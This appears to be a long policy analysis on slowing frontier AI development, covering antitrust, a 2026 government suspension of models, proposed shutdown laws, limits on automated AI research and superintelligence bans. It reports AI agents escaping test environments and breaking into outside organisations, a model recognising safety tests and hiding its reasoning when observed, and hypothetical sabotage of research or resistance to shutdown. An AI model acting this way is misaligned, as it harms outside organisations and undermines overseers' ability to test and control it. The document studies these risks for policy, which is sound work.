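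The effect of one company's pause depends on its lead. If the leading developer is L weeks ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for d weeks, the world's most capable model arrives later by the smaller of the two numbers, min(d, L). With a four-week lead, a six-week pause delays the most capable model by only four weeks and leaves the rival two weeks ahead. If both companies pause for six weeks, the delay is the full six weeks and the leader keeps its four-week lead.

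AI companies have small leads over each other. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that the top American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Safeguards can also put a careful company at a disadvantage. If monitoring adds 20% to the computation a task needs, a rival that skips it can do 20% more work on the same chips. Commercial rivals seldom restrain themselves as scientists may. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the biologists who agreed on limits for DNA research at Asilomar in 1975 with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

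The formula leaves out two benefits of acting alone. The company's own model may be safer when it arrives, and rivals may follow its example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the second effect a "race to the top". There is some evidence for it, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators. But an example has more influence when it comes from the leading company, so Anthropic has a reason to keep pushing the frontier forward. Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, which is a bad trade-off if Anthropic's own standards are inadequate.

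### What antitrust law allows

Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing to pause together, but US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay new models would leave customers with fewer products to choose from, and a court might reject it even if its purpose was good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers could argue that their agreement concerned safety, not price, but they would still be taking a considerable risk because customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

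Antitrust law leaves room for much cooperation. Any company can pause on its own, and companies can lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. They can probably also share safety research and develop common tests. The legal risk rises when they agree on release dates or limits on training. Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, while Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. Both can be right, because Altman was talking about safety work in general and Amodei about limits on the pace of progress.

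Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but that would not prevent a private lawsuit. An article listed in Just Security's *Emerging technology* section argues that any state could make such cooperation legal. Under Supreme Court precedent, a state can shield companies from federal antitrust law if it clearly adopts a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises what they do. The state would therefore need officials who could judge whether a pause was justified, and could not simply invite developers to settle a schedule among themselves.

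### What a legal duty would add

The easiest safeguards for a law to require are those that leading companies have already adopted, such as filters for biological weapons and protection against theft. These have proved practical, so a legal duty would mainly affect companies that lack them. It would also remove much of the disadvantage that careful companies face, at least against others in the same market. The law could also require an outside check before a developer resumes training after a serious failure, a check that OpenAI did not need in October.

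A legal duty could also prevent companies from weakening a promise just before it applies. California's 30-day publication rule doesn't do this. A better rule would require 60 days' notice *before* a weaker version takes effect and keep the old version in force for any model already in training. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard for Claude Opus 4 eight days before release. Companies should be able to strengthen their policies immediately, and a regulator could waive the notice period if a test turned out to be faulty. Companies would probably respond by making vaguer promises from the start, so the rule would work properly only alongside a minimum standard.

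The law would still have to deal with unclear test results. It could presume that a model has crossed a threshold unless the developer shows otherwise, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI did voluntarily. But as more models pass the quick tests, this presumption would cover more companies, including some that can't afford a long laboratory trial.

That cost lends some support to the suspicion that large developers want rules to keep out smaller ones. Vice President JD Vance said their requests for regulation came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to Amodei's proposals on similar grounds and asked who would control the officials with power over AI. Limiting the duty to the largest developers would address much of the concern about keeping out smaller ones, and a right of appeal would help with the concern about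 officials' power.

Congress may not act soon, especially while President Trump opposes a slowdown. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. California could start by adding the notice rule to SB 53.

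## When should a government be able to stop a model?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, which stayed under restrictions for 18 days. It had no AI law to rely on, so it used export controls, and it published neither the order nor the evidence. Officials should have a proper power to stop a dangerous model immediately and on incomplete evidence, but only for about two weeks. To extend the stop, they should have to convince a judge. None of the three main American proposals does quite this.

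### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models, including foreigners living in the US and its own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

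According to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards. Anyone who did so could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them, and outsiders could not tell who was right.

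Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the government require a licence when an export might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown considers this use of both powers new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. Concern about Chinese and Russian military intelligence also hardly explains an order that covered every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but a court may never rule on whether it was legal now that it has ended.

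On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order to let Anthropic's foreign employees and selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. His letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models.

The order also seems to have affected Anthropic's rivals. On 26 June another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners. No published rule required this, but the developer had just seen Anthropic lose its best products and had good reason to agree.

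The government acted quickly, as it should in an emergency, but it did not have to publish a finding, hold a hearing or set an end date. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) mentions speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. The speculation may be unfair, but nobody can rule it out while the evidence stays secret. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

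### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

As far as is publicly known, the attacks that officials feared in June had not happened, but AI agents were already breaking into real organisations by themselves. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that went back to April. In one case, harmful software from a model ran on 15 outside systems. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. The California Governor's announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

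None of these cases is known to have killed anyone or caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage, and no government seems to have ordered a halt in response. OpenAI's pauses were its own decision. The US government stopped two models because of what people might do with them, but left the response to the companies when models actually attacked someone.

Officials also can't act on an incident until they know about it. The earliest of Anthropic's break-ins came about two months before the June order but became public only a month after the order ended. A power to stop models must therefore come with a duty to report break-ins promptly, even when they cause little damage.

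### Three proposed powers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed of the three proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, and the bill defines a catastrophe much as California's SB 53 does, with a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage.

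The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The company could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

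Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by a bill-tracking service, adds that deliberate violations could bring up to ten years in prison. The prison term probably matters more than the fine to a company like Alder, which earns about $55 million a day.

The bill would also give the secretary a source of warnings besides the developer. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed outside verifier with access to their unredacted records. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary.

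The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws, so it misses the same small but dangerous models. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. The emergency power described here is from the July version. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November, and its best-known changes concern state law and disclosure, but no bill text has followed.

Anthropic has reportedly been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which would make a halt much harder to obtain. Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode, describes the bill's test in a collection of reactions to the leaked text on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. The head of an agency would have to show in detail that a model was about to kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and that no alternative would prevent it. A federal judge would decide without deferring to the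 agency. The judge would also have to consider how a restriction would harm the developer and others, but Calvin found no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

California's proposal is the least developed but potentially the fastest. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to prepare shutdown plans for their models and have the plans verified. To adopt these recommendations, the legislature would still have to define an emergency and decide which official could declare one.

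| | FRONTIER Act (July version) | Anthropic's draft | California's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must officials show? | An imminent risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage | Imminent harm on a similar scale, and that no alternative would prevent it | An emergency, which the legislature would have to define |
| Who decides? | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, at an agency's request | The state |
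| How fast? | At once, if there is no time for notice | Once the agency has made its case in court | Immediately |
| What review follows? | A hearing, then the federal courts | Presumably an appeal, since a judge has already reviewed the case | Court review after the order |
| When does the order end? | After 45 days, or 90 for a final order, unless the secretary renews it; sooner if the risk passes | Presumably when the court decides | For the legislature to settle |

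### One incident under each proposal

Suppose that on Friday 5 February 2027, while Alder's new model is still in internal use, some of its agents escape from a test. They break into a company that manages medicine records for 40 hospitals. Several hospitals cancel operations, two patients are seriously harmed, and the damage is about $30 million. Alder cuts the agents off by Saturday morning and says it has fixed the fault. But according to its logs, the agents had been looking for other hospital systems, and Alder wants to restart the test on Monday.

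Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could probably stop Alder on Monday 8 February. Two injuries and $30 million are far below the bill's figures, but the bill concerns the risk of a catastrophe, not the harm so far, and a second attack on more hospitals could be much worse. The provisional order would expire on 25 March. If a final order followed at once, it could last until 23 June, almost three months after Alder's planned release. At the hearing, Alder would argue that it had fixed the fault, so no catastrophe was impending. The outcome would then depend largely on how strictly the hearing officer read the word "imminent".

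Under Anthropic's draft, the agency would probably fail. It would have to show that a catastrophe was about to happen, when most of the evidence was on Alder's computers. It would also have to show that no milder step would work, and Alder could offer an obvious one, such as running the test without an internet connection. Federal judges can act within a day when they have to, but the agency would struggle to prepare a detailed case over one weekend.

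California could order a shutdown on Friday night if the legislature had defined an emergency to include an attack on hospitals. That could protect patients over the weekend, when nobody yet knew whether Alder had found all the agents. But if Alder's repair was sound, the company would lose days or weeks of work waiting for a court. The state would also have no deadline for ending the order unless the legislature set one.

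A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might well have missed that breach too, because the breach involved an unreleased model and began in a test. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that, after the same breach, Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, asked for new language on containing models.

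### High bars and political abuse

How much evidence officials should need depends partly on what a halt costs. If a halt costs C and would prevent a disaster that costs L, and the chance of that disaster is p, the halt is worthwhile when p × L > C, or p > C / L. Suppose keeping Alder's unreleased model switched off for two weeks costs $40 million. If this would prevent a $1 billion disaster, it is worthwhile when the chance of that disaster is above 4%. Withdrawing a released model that thousands of businesses depend on might cost $500 million, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

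These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the halt works, but the example shows why a single high bar is a bad idea. A short halt to a model in internal use can be sensible even when a disaster is quite unlikely, but a judge who had to find a catastrophe imminent would refuse it. Better evidence might also not arrive until the attack itself. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Anthropic's draft would make it even harder for a court to block an AI that threatens everyone.

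The case for a high bar is that a president could use the power against a company he dislikes. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gives this as a possible justification for Anthropic's approach, although he considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. The June order makes the worry more credible. A developer could lose its whole lead over its rivals during a 45-day suspension, even if it won the hearing. Officials might not have to issue an order, because a company that feared one could concede something unrelated, such as the terms of a military contract.

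The FRONTIER Act would partly protect against this, because its emergency process would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could avoid that process by citing another ground, such as foreign military intelligence, which Lutnick cited. Congress would therefore also have to stop officials from using export controls to shut down a model worldwide.

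A short deadline protects companies better than a high standard of evidence, because it limits the damage from a mistaken order without blocking a justified one. Officials should be able to stop a model for up to 14 days if they have reasonable grounds to expect serious harm, and only a judge should be able to extend the order. Officials should publish their reasons within a few days, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. They should also have to check whether rival models have the same weakness, which would have tested Anthropic's main complaint in June. Under the 14-day limit, Lutnick would have needed a judge's approval to extend his order by 26 June, the day he relaxed it.

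Two weeks is not long to investigate a complicated failure, so the government would need its own experts. Federal legislation could help. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that the House Republicans' bill would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for a federal centre that tests AI and develops standards. Judges could also rely on the centre's findings, but they would need to hear from independent experts too, because the centre is part of the Commerce Department.

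A government should also be able to restrict a model without switching it off. In June an order about foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no quick way to do anything narrower. California's proposal for verified shutdown plans would help, whoever holds the power to stop a model. The plans should include smaller steps, such as disconnecting agents from the internet or limiting a model to approved customers. The plans would do little once someone had stolen a model or its developer had published it for download, so officials need to be able to act before release.

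### Congress, the veto and pre-emption

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, starting in January 2027. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

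Trump opposes slowing AI down, but he might not veto every bill that lets the government stop a model. His commerce secretary has already stopped two, and the FRONTIER Act would give that power a firmer legal basis. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models, though the law firm expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

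The bigger obstacle may be pre-emption, where a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026). That draft covered laws on how companies build models but not laws on how people use them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The July bill is narrower and would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

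Even people who want a federal law disagree about whether this trade-off is acceptable. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, called the July version an improvement but criticised it for lacking a whistleblower channel. Such a channel also matters in emergencies, because a developer's employees may be the first to see that a model is dangerous.

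Trahan's November revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The revision would protect the public better, but it would probably be harder to pass because it would not create the single national rulebook that many Republicans and AI companies most want from a federal law.

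Obernolte therefore has a reason to hurry. In September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, and Vedomosti reported in late November that he still wanted the House to approve the summer's legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January. Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of trying to get pre-emption from a Republican Congress in the same few weeks. Lieu also wants his bill passed before January, but he will be in the House leadership after that and can wait.

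California may well act first. Governor Newsom leaves office in January, so the proposal needs his successor's support, but the state doesn't need the president's signature. A shutdown order from California would also have a wide effect, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act might leave states the power to order shutdowns, because shutdown orders are not among the three subjects it bars states from regulating. Calvin reads Anthropic's draft as blocking that power. The argument for blocking it is that one government could order a developer to stop a model while another allowed it to continue. But Congress could let a federal court settle such conflicts. It should not take the power away from the states until a federal authority has the same power and the staff to use it.

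## What rules would apply once AI does most AI research?

No EU or US law limits how much of its research an AI company may hand over to its own models. By late 2026 AI was speeding up research at the leading companies, probably by a lot at Anthropic, but people still came up with most of the important ideas. Governments should start by making companies disclose how much research they automate, because outsiders know very little about it. Limits may become necessary soon afterwards. Barring the newest models from AI research looks the most workable, whereas a cap on assessed risk needs estimates that nobody can yet make reliably.

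### Why this stage may need its own rules

Most duties in current law centre on a model's release, but a company that automates its research may have little reason to release anything for a while. Alder could use one unreleased model to build a second, and the second to build a third, before officials learned much about the first. The state laws would require only summaries of the risks from internal use, and the EU's AI Act might not apply at all if Alder kept the models to itself.

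Reports also go out of date sooner. If Alder improved its models at twice the old pace, a quarterly summary would cover what used to be six months of progress.

Capable models might also sabotage AI research or train their successors to share their own aims instead of the company's, a possibility raised in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Tests of a successor might not reveal those aims. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading.

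Automated research could also concentrate power. According to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, Anthropic's researchers automate much of their work with the company's best models, while outsiders face restrictions on using them to do the same. These restrictions may be justified on safety grounds, but they let a private company decide who can improve AI fastest.

### How much AI has sped up research so far

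OpenAI mainly measures how much its agents do and how often they succeed. In September it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours had risen from 13% in March to 35% in October. It also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

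These figures measure activity better than progress. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the agents' daily work per researcher grew elevenfold, from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 such days. But OpenAI's models have improved by only 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for the frontier since late 2024. Specialists at OpenAI still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one pre-training specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

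Anthropic's figures suggest a larger effect. In September the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

METR's November assessment relied more on test results, though its staff also interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks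 less than others do.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, the remaining 20% means it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That weakens one version of Imas and Garicano's explanation, though spending on staff or experiments could still matter.

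Even a true doubling would not be recursive self-improvement in the strong sense. Employees told METR that AI mostly assisted people and did little research entirely by itself. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

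A speed-up in AI research sustains itself only if better models increase research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose each doubling of the models' ability multiplies total research effort by m, while the next doubling needs d times as much effort because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Each doubling then takes d/m times as long as the last. If m = 2 and d = 1.5, a doubling that took 12 months is followed by one of 9 months and then one of about 7, and progress keeps accelerating. If m = 2 and d = 3, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. A company could be working at twice its old pace in either case.

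According to findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR did not find a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

Forecasters draw different conclusions from this evidence. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date from about 2030 to 2027 for an AI that can take over AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of that happening in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting, though he also thinks any plan that relies on having longer is bad. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find good support for rapid progress towards automated research, but are less sure how much automation would speed up AI capabilities or whether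 it would create severe risks.

### Disclosure and California's proposed cap

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a good argument for compulsory disclosure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up research greatly but by less than a factor of two, and added in the private version that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

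McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, writing that the missing evidence was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep it from rivals, but not from a regulator with secure premises. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could obtain the evidence without a new law.

California's November report would require developers to routinely disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. Suppose Alder reported that research agents used 5% of its chips in January and 30% in June. Officials could see from the rise that something had changed, even if neither number meant much alone. But OpenAI's experience suggests that agent activity can grow far faster than results, so companies should also report how their unreleased models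 perform. OpenAI wants a legal requirement to publish signs of self-improvement.

The same report would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. The legislature would have to write a much tighter definition. Otherwise Alder could employ one person to click "approve" on hundreds of changes a day and claim that a human was involved. A cap on the computing power that research agents use would be harder to evade, though it would restrict useful safety experiments as much as dangerous experiments.

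The cap may also be the hardest part to pass. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but did not mention the cap in the statement CalMatters quoted. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but only if a catastrophe is imminent, and a catastrophe might never look imminent during a steady acceleration.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

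More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the ability to slow down, which is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. Their views deserve some weight because many of them can see evidence that their employers do not publish.

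The employees turned to the government because a company that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are not convinced that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm, especially if the government handles it badly, but they would still prepare for it. Officials would first define the point at which automated research becomes severely risky. They would push companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI only if research passed that point. Any measure should have few downsides if the danger never appears, and it should not put careful companies at a disadvantage. These conditions are sensible, but the government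 would need good internal data from companies to know when research had passed that point.

Little finished policy exists. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the work on preparing society for the risks of automated research as "less developed" than its other proposals. The AI Futures Project wrote up its ideas in about a week in response to the letter and proposed four possible limits.

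| Limit | How officials would check it | How a company might evade it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Look for chips doing anything except serving customers | Stockpile training data beforehand | Progress stops, possibly including safety research |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Auditors inside the company trace what its chips do | Have a friendly customer do the research | Much slower progress, and some trade secrets |
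| Only older models for AI research | Auditors review what staff and agents use new models for | Describe AI research as ordinary software work | Researchers lose their best tools |
| Cap on assessed risk | Outside experts estimate the risk | Put pressure on the experts | A large and skilled body of assessors |

### A pause or fixed shares of computing power

The government could enforce a pause by making developers use all their computing power to serve outside customers. People would keep using today's chatbots, and the companies would keep earning money from them. But staff could still find more efficient ways to run the models, so progress might jump when the pause ended. A strict pause would also stop safety experiments that need computing power, and exempting them would force officials to distinguish safety research from other research. The AI Futures Project treats the pause as a stopgap,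 which seems right. A government could abuse the pause by choosing an end date that suits a favoured company.

Rules that fix how a developer divides its computing power would last longer. A developer might have to use 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5% for making its models more capable. If Alder owned 100,000 chips, it could use 5,000 of them for this work, and the training run that took 87 days on all of them would take almost five years. But the limit loosens as a company buys more chips. If Alder doubled its stock every year, the same run would take about two years.

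The publication rule is a clever way to deal with the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research. If Alder disguised capability research as safety work, it would pay the full cost and then share the results with its rivals. But Alder might keep its best code out of those experiments, which would make them less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and let auditors approve some redactions.

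The 70% share needs its own safeguards. An outside company could use Alder's models to generate training data and sell it back to Alder, so Alder would have to stop buying such data and stop training on customers' conversations. Auditors with access to internal systems could check most of this, and protected whistleblowers would help. The percentages would be the same for every company, so a government would find it difficult to use them against one in particular.

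The timing of the slowdown is a bigger weakness. The AI Futures Project expects fixed shares to add most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. Extra time is more useful later, when a mistake could do more damage and models can help more with safety research.

### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

Another rule would allow companies to use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. Alder's model finished training in late December 2026. Customers could use it from its release on 1 April 2027, but Alder could not use it for AI research until late September, which would give the public about six months to find its faults first.

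This rule tightens automatically when progress speeds up. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles 2.5 times in nine months. The newest model could then handle tasks about 5.7 times as long as the limit for the model that researchers were allowed to use. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, it could handle tasks 32 times as long. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly have less reason to object, because the rule would have little effect if they were right.

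Enforcement would be fairly intrusive. Auditors would have to decide whether each use of a new model counted as AI research. Speeding up the training code would count, but a lot of software work falls between that and fixing the payroll system, which would not. AI reviewers could help, and a company could wipe their memories afterwards to protect its secrets. Further training would have to restart the nine-month clock, because otherwise Alder could keep improving an old model indefinitely. Restarting it would discourage useful repairs unless the law exempted minor ones.

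If the rule applied only to American developers' own research, a Chinese company could use Alder's latest model to improve its AI while Alder could not. Alder would have to block its customers from doing this, and it would not catch every case. The rule would therefore work much better if several countries adopted it, or if access to the newest models remained limited. It would still be a reasonable first restriction to try, perhaps with a three-month delay.

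### A cap on assessed risk

Under the most ambitious proposal, the government would limit the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking control from humans. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate that chance for each company. Alder could then choose its own way to stay below the limit, for example by using a safer method that needed ten times as much computation.

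The AI Futures Project gives 1% a month as an example. This is much less cautious than it sounds. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42

If three independent companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. The figure is so high because the group's example assumes that full-speed development would carry a 75% risk and that the US could cut this to around 40% while staying ahead of China. If the companies shared the same weaknesses and always failed together, the total would be 1 − 0.99^18, or about 17%. To keep the total for three independent companies at 1%, each would need a monthly limit of about 0.019%, or one in 5,400. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour.

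A monthly cap also doesn't reward companies for slowing down. If the same work took 24 months at 1% a month, the total risk would rise to about 52%. A better rule would give each company one risk allowance for the whole period, so that taking longer would help only if it made the work safer.

But nobody can check such estimates against experience, since the disaster has not happened. Two reasonable assessors might put the monthly risk at 0.5% and 5%, and only the first would let the company continue. Experts can disagree even without putting a number on the risk. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low, but METR (2026) judged that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

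The stakes would also put assessors under great pressure. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors already feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. California's panel suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, which would remove some of that pressure but give the state more influence. A government that disliked one company could pressure that company's assessors, and bias would be hard to prove because assessments rely largely on judgement. Assessors should publish estimates for a few years before the law makes any of them binding.

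### China and the starting point

Any American limit would use up part of the US lead over China. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. American limits could therefore gain about a year at most, unless China adopted its own. These estimates are very rough, and a government that relied on them would need to be ready to change its policy.

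The group would impose strict limits once AI could fully automate software engineering, which it defines as when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. OpenAI asked a milder version of that question in its survey. Some members would start now and others see little benefit in that, but all support trials, particularly of a safety share between 5% and 20%.

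A security requirement might be the easiest condition to pass first. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that Congress could make companies protect their models from Chinese theft before they train more powerful ones. He thinks both parties might support this. The requirement would slow only the companies that failed to meet it, and would make the companies' next models harder for China to copy.

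## What rules are proposed for superintelligence?

Bills in the US and the UK would ban superintelligence, and a group of researchers has drafted an international agreement to stop anyone from building it. None of these is close to becoming law. The American bill's wording is too broad and would probably outlaw models that companies already sell. The draft agreement is better designed, because most of its limits apply to things that inspectors can count. But it would work only if the US and China let each other's inspectors into their data centres, and as of autumn 2026 the two governments had only agreed to talk.

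### Banning something that does not exist

A ban on superintelligence has to work before anyone builds a superintelligent system. Such a system might resist being shut down or copy itself to other computers, so officials could not safely wait to confiscate the first one.

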